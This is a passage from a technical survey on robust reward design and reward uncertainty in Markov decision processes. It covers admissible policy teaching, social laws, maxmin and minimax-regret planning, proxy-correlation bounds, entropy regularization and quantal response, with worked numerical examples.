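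Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, allow random policies and limit the damage they can do rather than ruling it out. In one example, an attacker on a grid can reach a target worth 3 or a target worth 2, and the defender places a decoy on the way to the second. A decoy worth 1 makes the two routes equally good, so the defender can't count on the attacker choosing the one with the decoy. If the defender can make the decoy worth 1.2, that route is better by 0.2. In general, if every deterministic policy that is not optimal is worse than the optimum by at least b, the designer keeps at least 1 − ε/b of its best payoff against any policy within ε of optimal. With b = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the attacker can avoid the decoy at most a quarter of the time, so the defender keeps at least 75 percent.

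Wu and colleagues also show why forcing a single policy can be the wrong goal. With one obstacle removed from the grid, two routes lead past the decoy and always earn the attacker the same amount, so the defender cannot use rewards to make either one the unique best reply. But the defender doesn't mind which one the attacker takes.

### The cost of the cheapest reward

A simple penalty always works for deterministic policies if at least one of them is admissible. Let D be the best score under R₀ minus the best admissible score, and let μ_min be the smallest positive share of time that any deterministic policy spends in a state. Suppose we subtract (D + ε)/μ_min from the reward of every forbidden action. A policy that takes one then loses at least D + ε, which puts it at least ε below the best admissible policy. Admissible policies keep their original scores, so every policy left in the near-optimal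 set scores within ε of the best admissible policy.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest change to the reward that makes every near-optimal policy admissible. Even approximating the size of that change is NP-hard to within a factor just below √(|S|·|A|), which is about 20 for 100 states and 4 actions. The difficulty comes from having to choose among exponentially many admissible policies. Forcing one given policy is much easier, and they give an efficient approximate method for it.

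They therefore replace the original problem with a search for the admissible policy that is best to force, counting both cost and performance. This is still NP-hard, but its solution meets the original constraint, and its objective is at most (ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|) worse than the optimum. They also bound the cost of the change plus w times the lost score. For the best solution of the replacement problem, this total lies between

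[w + (1−γ)/2] · D and [w + 1/μ_min] · D + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S|·|A|).

With γ = 0.9, w = 1, D = 0.5, ε = 0.1, μ_min = 0.01 and 400 state-action pairs, the lower bound is about 0.5 and the upper bound is about 250. Most of the upper bound comes from its last term, which is needed to enforce the tolerance in rarely visited states. A second pair of bounds replaces D with the largest loss that an admissible policy must incur in any state it visits, but has the same last term.

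Their algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, starts from the best admissible policy and estimates how much the reward must change to force it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, starting where the policy's action loses most compared with the optimal one. In each state, it tries adding the policy's action to those already banned and finds the best remaining policy. It switches to that policy only if the objective improves, so the result is never worse than the starting point. The search ends when no further ban helps.

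Banihashem and colleagues tested it on three small grids with γ = 0.9, w = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, the system must keep away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, it must not take an action leading to a goal worth 50, because someone might hijack that action after deployment. In the third, it must not walk on grass, although the original reward gives 10 for doing so. The table shows the cost of the change minus the weighted performance, so lower is better.

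| Policy the designer forces | Cliff | Hijacked action | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, ignoring the ban | 0.27 | −2.04 | −9.54 |
| Best admissible policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| Admissible policy with the smallest worst loss in any state | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Constrain&Optimize | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

The search improved on the best admissible policy in two of the three grids. In the second, it steered the system to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10, because that required a smaller change to the reward. The policy with the smallest worst loss did badly on the cliff, where it moved back and forth between the start and the next square. All these methods need a complete table of states and actions, which limits them to small environments.

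The cost term matters most when the designer pays for the change, for instance by offering a person extra incentives. A developer can usually change its own training reward for free, and in that case the NP-hardness matters less than whether training ever reaches the penalized states.

### Social laws: restricting actions directly

A designer can also forbid some actions and then check whether the remaining optimal policies are acceptable. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) do this in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* for several agents that share an environment, such as vehicles on a road. A *social law* restricts every agent's actions, as a one-way rule does. Each agent obeys it but otherwise plans as if the others were following a default policy, such as doing nothing.

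The check has three steps:

1. For each agent i, solve its own planning problem. This gives its best return E_i and a menu of all its optimal actions in every state.
2. Combine the agents in one decision process where each may use only its menu, and find the joint behavior that is worst for agent i. As with the treatment menus, reversing the sign of i's reward makes this an ordinary decision problem. Call the resulting return F_i.
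3. Compute α, the smallest ratio F_i/E_i over all agents.

If rewards are positive and every agent takes only optimal actions in every state, agent i earns at least αE_i. No larger α would be valid for all agents.

For example, two agents start at opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid. Each earns 1 for reaching the other's starting corner, but both earn nothing if they collide. Each has two equally short routes, and they collide if both pass through the same corner, so α is 0. A law that allows only clockwise movement keeps them apart and raises α to 1.

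Fernandez and colleagues found the same pattern on longer grids, where they used penalties instead of positive rewards. The clockwise law restored full robustness when moves always succeeded, but not when agents sometimes slipped. Robustness alone doesn't make a law worthwhile, because the law can also lower E_i. Requiring agents to move slowly prevented slips, but on larger grids with the clockwise law, the loss from moving slowly outweighed the gain from avoiding slips.

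The method relies on menus completely describing the set of exactly optimal policies. Fernandez and colleagues call allowing each agent a suboptimality level β, by adding every action that loses at most β, a simple exercise. In the corner example, suppose the agents can also wait, and γ = 0.99. Waiting one step loses 1 percent of an agent's return, so β = 0.01 allows it. In the worst case, one agent then waits twice in its corner until the other runs into it, and α falls from 1 to 0 despite the law.

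These larger menus also differ from the near-optimal set. They allow an agent to wait forever, losing its whole return one percent at a time. They include every deterministic policy whose shortfall is at most β from every state, but exclude policies that are near-optimal only from the start.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Both approaches depend on the modelled environment. Admissible policy teaching does not restrict what a policy does in states it never visits in the model, so the system may do anything if it reaches such a state in deployment. Modelling several environments may not solve this. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

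The designer must also know what to forbid. A designer who can score harm numerically could instead look for the largest menus whose worst choices still keep harm within a limit. Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that finding the largest near-optimal menus is NP-complete. Song and Marrero have since proved that a version with weights on the actions is NP-hard, even when the model is known exactly. Their practical method starts from menus that pass the check, adds one action at a time and rechecks after each one.

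Leaving a harmful action off the list of forbidden actions is most dangerous when the designer changes the reward as little as possible. Suppose the third action in the request example, worth 0.95, turns out to be harmful. Admissible policy teaching left it within the tolerance because nobody had forbidden it. Forcing the best action would have excluded it, but would have required a reward change of 0.35 instead of 0.28.

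## What other ways are there to describe the uncertainty?

The near-optimal set represents uncertainty about a reward as a range of behavior. A planner can also work with a range of rewards, add a penalty to its objective, or assign probabilities. In much of the research on these alternatives, the uncertain reward is the planner's own goal, or that of a person it works for, and the planner chooses the policy itself. A mistake about that reward changes how good the policy is, but not what anyone else does. The tax authority is instead uncertain about another agent's reward. If it is wrong, the agent may behave differently than expected, and the authority's payoff may drop suddenly.

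### An adversary that chooses the reward

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, consider a system that watches an expert and then has to act well under the same unknown reward. The reward is therefore the planner's own goal. Write J_r(π) for the return of π under reward r. If the expert's policy π_E is within ε of optimal, the true reward belongs to

R = { r : max over π of J_r(π) − J_r(π_E) ≤ ε }.

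This is the near-optimality condition with the roles reversed, since the policy is now fixed and the reward varies. The planner picks the policy with the highest guaranteed return, the *maxmin* policy:

max over π of [ min over r in R of J_r(π) ].

In their example the expert takes the top of two routes, and the true reward is one of two basis rewards or a weighted average of them:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
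|---|---|---|
| **Top route (expert)** | 100 | 70 |
| **Bottom route** | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, both rewards are possible, because the expert is only 20 short of optimal under reward 2. The top route guarantees 70 and the bottom route 90, so the planner takes the bottom route. For any ε up to 20, the top route guarantees 90 − ε, so even the slightest doubt about the expert makes the planner give up a route that may be worth 10 more.

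The guarantee holds if the expert is within ε of optimal and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Several experts can each contribute a set of rewards, even from different environments, and the planner keeps the rewards that are in every set. Huang and colleagues prove that a planner with a fast solver for ordinary decision problems can find the maxmin policy in polynomial time. They also give a simpler iterative method whose error shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds.

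Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer *minimax regret*. Their planner acts for a user whose preferences it knows only within limits, so the reward is again its own goal. It minimizes the most it could lose by not knowing the reward:

min over π of [ max over r in R of ( max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ) ].

If the minimax regret is 5, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 5 under any reward in R. In the route example with ε = 25, the top route could lose 20 and the bottom route 10. Taking the top route a third of the time limits the loss to 6.7. With ε = 3, the top route could lose only 3, and the best plan takes it 77 percent of the time. The minimax regret planner then follows the nearly optimal expert most of the time, while the maxmin planner still takes the bottom route.

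Maxmin planning also depends on constants that don't affect any comparison. Suppose we subtract 25 from both routes under reward 1. The maxmin planner now takes the top route 83 percent of the time, although neither route has improved relative to the other. Minimax regret doesn't change. This matters for rewards learned from people's comparisons, because those comparisons don't determine a common offset.

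Minimax regret is harder to compute. A follow-up, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, notes that the problem is NP-hard. The adversary picks both a reward and a comparison policy π′, but it needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some reward in R. If a partial list of these always contains a policy within η of the best, the resulting plan's maximum regret is within 2η of the minimum. In tests on small random problems, η fell below 1 percent of its initial value after 500 policies.

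The planner can also shrink R by asking the user whether a particular reward is at least some number. Regan and Boutilier choose the question by multiplying the width of each reward's remaining range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, visits that state and action. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the regret, so the planner doesn't ask about it.

### Rewards that the data cannot identify

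*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats reward sets more generally. Each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison, rules out some rewards. The planner then chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the remaining rewards. The loss depends on the task.

In their worked example, an analyst wants to know how much another agent, Alice, prefers one way of driving to another. Alice values three items on the road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the true difference in return is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that remain possible put this difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. An analyst who picked an arbitrary reward from the set, as most methods do, could be off by 1.64. Because the range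 includes zero, the analyst can't tell which way of driving Alice prefers, even with the midpoint estimate.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm comes close to the lowest worst-case loss with a polynomial amount of data, if some reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin. It compares two policies that the analyst already has and doesn't predict what Alice will do.

To predict behavior from a reward set, a planner has to work out the agent's best policy for every reward in the set and then take the worst of these policies for its own payoff:

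max over x of [ min over r in R, and over π optimal for r, of U(x, π) ].

If R contains every reward within δ of the learned one, this is the worst case over the small set of policies.

### Rewards correlated with a proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes the uncertainty with a correlation, because a bound on the largest error is hard to obtain. The learned reward r̂ is a proxy for the planner's own goal. The uncertainty set contains every reward whose correlation with r̂ is ρ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits.

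Scale all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over those visits. Every reward in the set then has the form

ρ · r̂ + √(1−ρ²) · z,

where z is any scaled reward uncorrelated with r̂, and the adversary picks z. Let g be the average proxy reward per step under the new policy, and let χ² measure how far its visits depart from the reference policy's. (χ² is the square of the shift s in Bakshi and Bose's robot search.) The new policy's average true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

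ρg − √(1−ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² removes the part of the shift that the proxy itself accounts for. With ρ = 0.6, g = 2 and χ² = 5, the guaranteed gain is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. With χ² = 13 and the same proxy reward, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.2. The bound requires that the new policy never go where the reference policy doesn't, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there. It still holds if the true correlation is higher than ρ, as long as g is positive.

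Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize this bound in five simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering grid and language-model training. In the pandemic setting, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the language-model setting, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion. A second version of the method also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features.

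The new policies had better worst-case returns than those from ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes the whole shift χ². This is unsurprising because the new method optimizes the worst case directly. In a more informative test, the finished traffic and pandemic policies were scored on 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

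Part of the improvement came from measuring the shift better, because ORPO also improved when Liu and colleagues trained its estimator for longer. The worst-case scores leave out trajectories that enter states and actions the reference policy never visits, where the bound fails. Nobody has a principled way to choose ρ when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return.

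### Regularization as a hidden adversary

Developers often add a bonus for randomness to an agent's reward. The usual bonus is the *entropy* of its choices, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero for a definite choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove that the bonus is equivalent to planning for the worst reward of the form

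r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a | s),

where the adversary may choose any policy q. The reward is the agent's own goal. The proof rests on the fact that the average of −log q(a), with actions drawn from π, is smallest when q equals π, and then it is exactly the entropy.

In their example, two actions give rewards of 2 and 1. Reward plus entropy is highest when the agent takes the first action with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73. Its expected reward is then 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58, for a total of 2.31. If the adversary sets q to the same probabilities, both actions give a reward of 2.31, so the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities. An agent that always takes the first action is guaranteed only 2.

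The guarantee of 2.31 doesn't cover the original rewards. Since −log q is never negative, the adversary can only raise rewards, and the original pair (2, 1) isn't in the set. Under that pair, the agent earns only 1.73. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, accordingly say that the method is not robust with respect to the reward used in training.

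In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite conclusion by penalizing the KL divergence from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. For two actions and an even reference, the penalty is log 2 minus the entropy, so the agent behaves the same, but every reward in the set is lower by log 2, or 0.69. The set now includes the original rewards (at q = ½), and the guarantee falls to 1.62, below 1.73. In this example, the disagreement results from a constant that doesn't affect the policy.

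The worst case in the corrected set lowers the first action's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the second's from 1 to 1.62. Randomizing helps because the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other. If each reward could be wrong by up to δ independently, the worst case would lower both by δ, so the agent should always take the first action. Regularization therefore protects against errors that lower one reward while raising the other, but doesn't help a planner that has only a separate bound on each reward's error.

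*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the result to any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. The adversary may choose any reward but incurs a penalty for departing from the original, and the regularized policy is optimal for the reward the adversary chooses. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the penalty for lowering every reward in a state by 1 is e − 1, about 1.7, and the penalty for lowering them by 3 is about 19.

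The policy in the two-action example is also quantal response with λ = 1, so an agent that follows quantal response behaves as if it were hedging against changes in its own reward. This hedging does not protect a planner whose payoff differs from the agent's.

### Probabilities over rewards

A planner who can say which rewards are more likely can give them more weight. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a probability distribution over rewards, usually inferred from demonstrations of the task. They maximize a weighted sum of the average return and the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 20 percent.

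In the route example, suppose reward 1 has a probability of 0.8 and reward 2 a probability of 0.2. The top route averages 94 overall and 70 in the worst fifth of cases, while the bottom route averages 90 in both. A planner that weighs these two averages against each other takes the top route if it gives the overall average a weight above 5/6. If the probabilities are wrong, the planner may choose the wrong route.

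The planner's choice also depends on what each policy's return is measured against. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) discusses measuring it relative to the demonstrator's return. The top route then scores 0 under both rewards, while the bottom route scores −10 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. The top route now does better both on average and in the worst fifth of cases, so the planner takes it whatever weight it gives to each. In general, measuring returns this way favors imitation where the reward is uncertain and allows improvement where it isn't.

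Brown and colleagues report better overall performance than with maxmin planning or averages alone. They add that the distribution is hard to compute for complex tasks because the standard method repeatedly solves a full decision problem. If the reward belongs to another agent, the planner must also predict that agent's reply for each possible reward before it can average its own payoff.

Uncertainty about a goal can make random behavior optimal. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) imagine a cookie hidden in one of two jars and an agent that uses the same policy at every attempt. The agent finds the cookie soonest, on average, if it chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that the cookie is there. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it should open the likelier jar two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. If it always opened the likelier jar, it would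 never find a cookie hidden in the other one. A planner who assumed the goal was known would mistake this randomness for error.

### Quantal response with risk aversion

Quantal response assigns probabilities to another agent's actions. It has performed both well and badly against people in security games, but it has a clear advantage over exact maximization when rewards are estimated. With two actions, errors of up to δ in each payoff change the predicted probabilities by at most λδ/2, whereas an exact maximizer can switch completely from one action to the other after an arbitrarily small change in payoffs.

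Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study this property when several agents respond to one another. In a *risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium*, each agent randomizes as in quantal response but also distrusts its prediction of the others. It imagines an adversary that replaces the predicted distribution p of their actions with another distribution q and pays a penalty for the difference. If the penalty is the KL divergence divided by τ, the agent's worst case is

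min over q of { E_q[u] + KL(q‖p)/τ } = −(1/τ) · log E_p[exp(−τu)].

A larger τ makes the agent more cautious, although the paper's experiments label low τ as the most cautious setting. Gonzales and colleagues show that a fixed set of possible distributions is a special case, with no penalty inside the set and an infinite one outside. The KL penalty doesn't correspond to any fixed set, because doubling all payoffs would double the worst case over such a set but doesn't double the formula above.

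They also prove that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs, and contrast this with Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the better Nash equilibrium jumps from one action to the other as α passes 1. However, the smoothness result requires a unique equilibrium. Quantal response alone doesn't guarantee one, so the agents must also be imprecise enough or cautious enough. For example, at α = 1 and without risk aversion, this game has three quantal response equilibria once λ exceeds 2.

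The researchers tested the idea in a stag hunt on a grid, where two agents earn 4 each for hunting stag together and 2 each if both hunt hare, but an agent that hunts stag alone earns nothing. Cautious agents settled on hare and earned a team return of about 20, while bolder ones hunted stag and earned about 60. When a partner began acting erratically, the cautious agents kept a much larger share of their return, but a bold pair could lose half its return and still earn more than a cautious one. In the cooking game Overcooked, caution had little effect on return in ordinary play, and agents trained for Nash equilibrium learned more slowly and earned less.

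### One problem under three descriptions

A port offers a shipping line one of three contracts, and the line then chooses full service, reduced service or leaving. Each cell lists the port's revenue first and the line's estimated payoff second. Full service is worth 8 to the line under every contract, because lower fees make up for the flexibility it loses to penalties.

| | Full service | Reduced service | Leaving |
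|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat fee** | 100, 8 | 60, 7.2 | 0, 4 |
| **Penalty for reducing** | 80, 8 | 50, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Penalty for reducing or leaving** | 70, 8 | 45, 1 | 0, −6 |

Suppose each of the line's payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.5, so the tolerance is ε = 1, and suppose quantal response has λ = 2. The last three columns give the port's worst-case revenue under each of the two sets and its average revenue under quantal response, with the best contract in bold.

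| Description | Behavior admitted under the flat fee | Flat fee | Penalty for reducing | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal set | Any mixture that loses the line at most 1 | 56.3 | 60 | **65** |
| Reward set | Full or reduced service | 60 | **80** | 70 |
| Quantal response | Full 83%, reduced 17%, leaving 0.03% | **93.3** | 79.9 | 70.0 |

A port using the reward set rejects the flat fee because a small reward error could make the line prefer reduced service. Under the second contract, full service is optimal for every allowed error. The near-optimal set still includes the line leaving a quarter of the time, at an average loss of 1, so a port using that set also pays for the penalty on leaving. Leaving that often would be optimal only if the reward error were at least 2.

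Quantal response treats reduced service as an occasional mistake. But the line could value full service at 7.5 and reduced service at 7.7, both within the allowed error. A line with those values that makes no mistakes would reduce service every time, and the port would earn 60 instead of 93.

The port can also apply the KL penalty to the quantal response forecast. At τ = 0.05 it still prefers the flat fee, at τ = 0.1 the second contract is slightly ahead, and at τ = 0.2 the third is far ahead, at 70 against about 41 and 40 for the other two. This happens because, for a quantal response forecast, each unit of the line's shortfall adds λ/τ to the KL penalty, much like in the Lagrangian form of the near-optimal set. At τ = 0.2, each unit adds 10. Leaving under the second contract then adds 40 to the penalty and does 80 of damage, so the adversary chooses it. Leaving under the third adds 140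 and does only 70 of damage, so the adversary does not choose it.

Alternatively, the port can keep λ = 2 and let an adversary move each of the line's payoffs by up to 0.5. The average revenue is then at least 76.0 under the flat fee, 79.3 under the second contract and 70.0 under the third. This model allows for slips as well as reward error and leads to the same contract choice as the reward set, but the port needs both a bound on the error and an estimate of λ.
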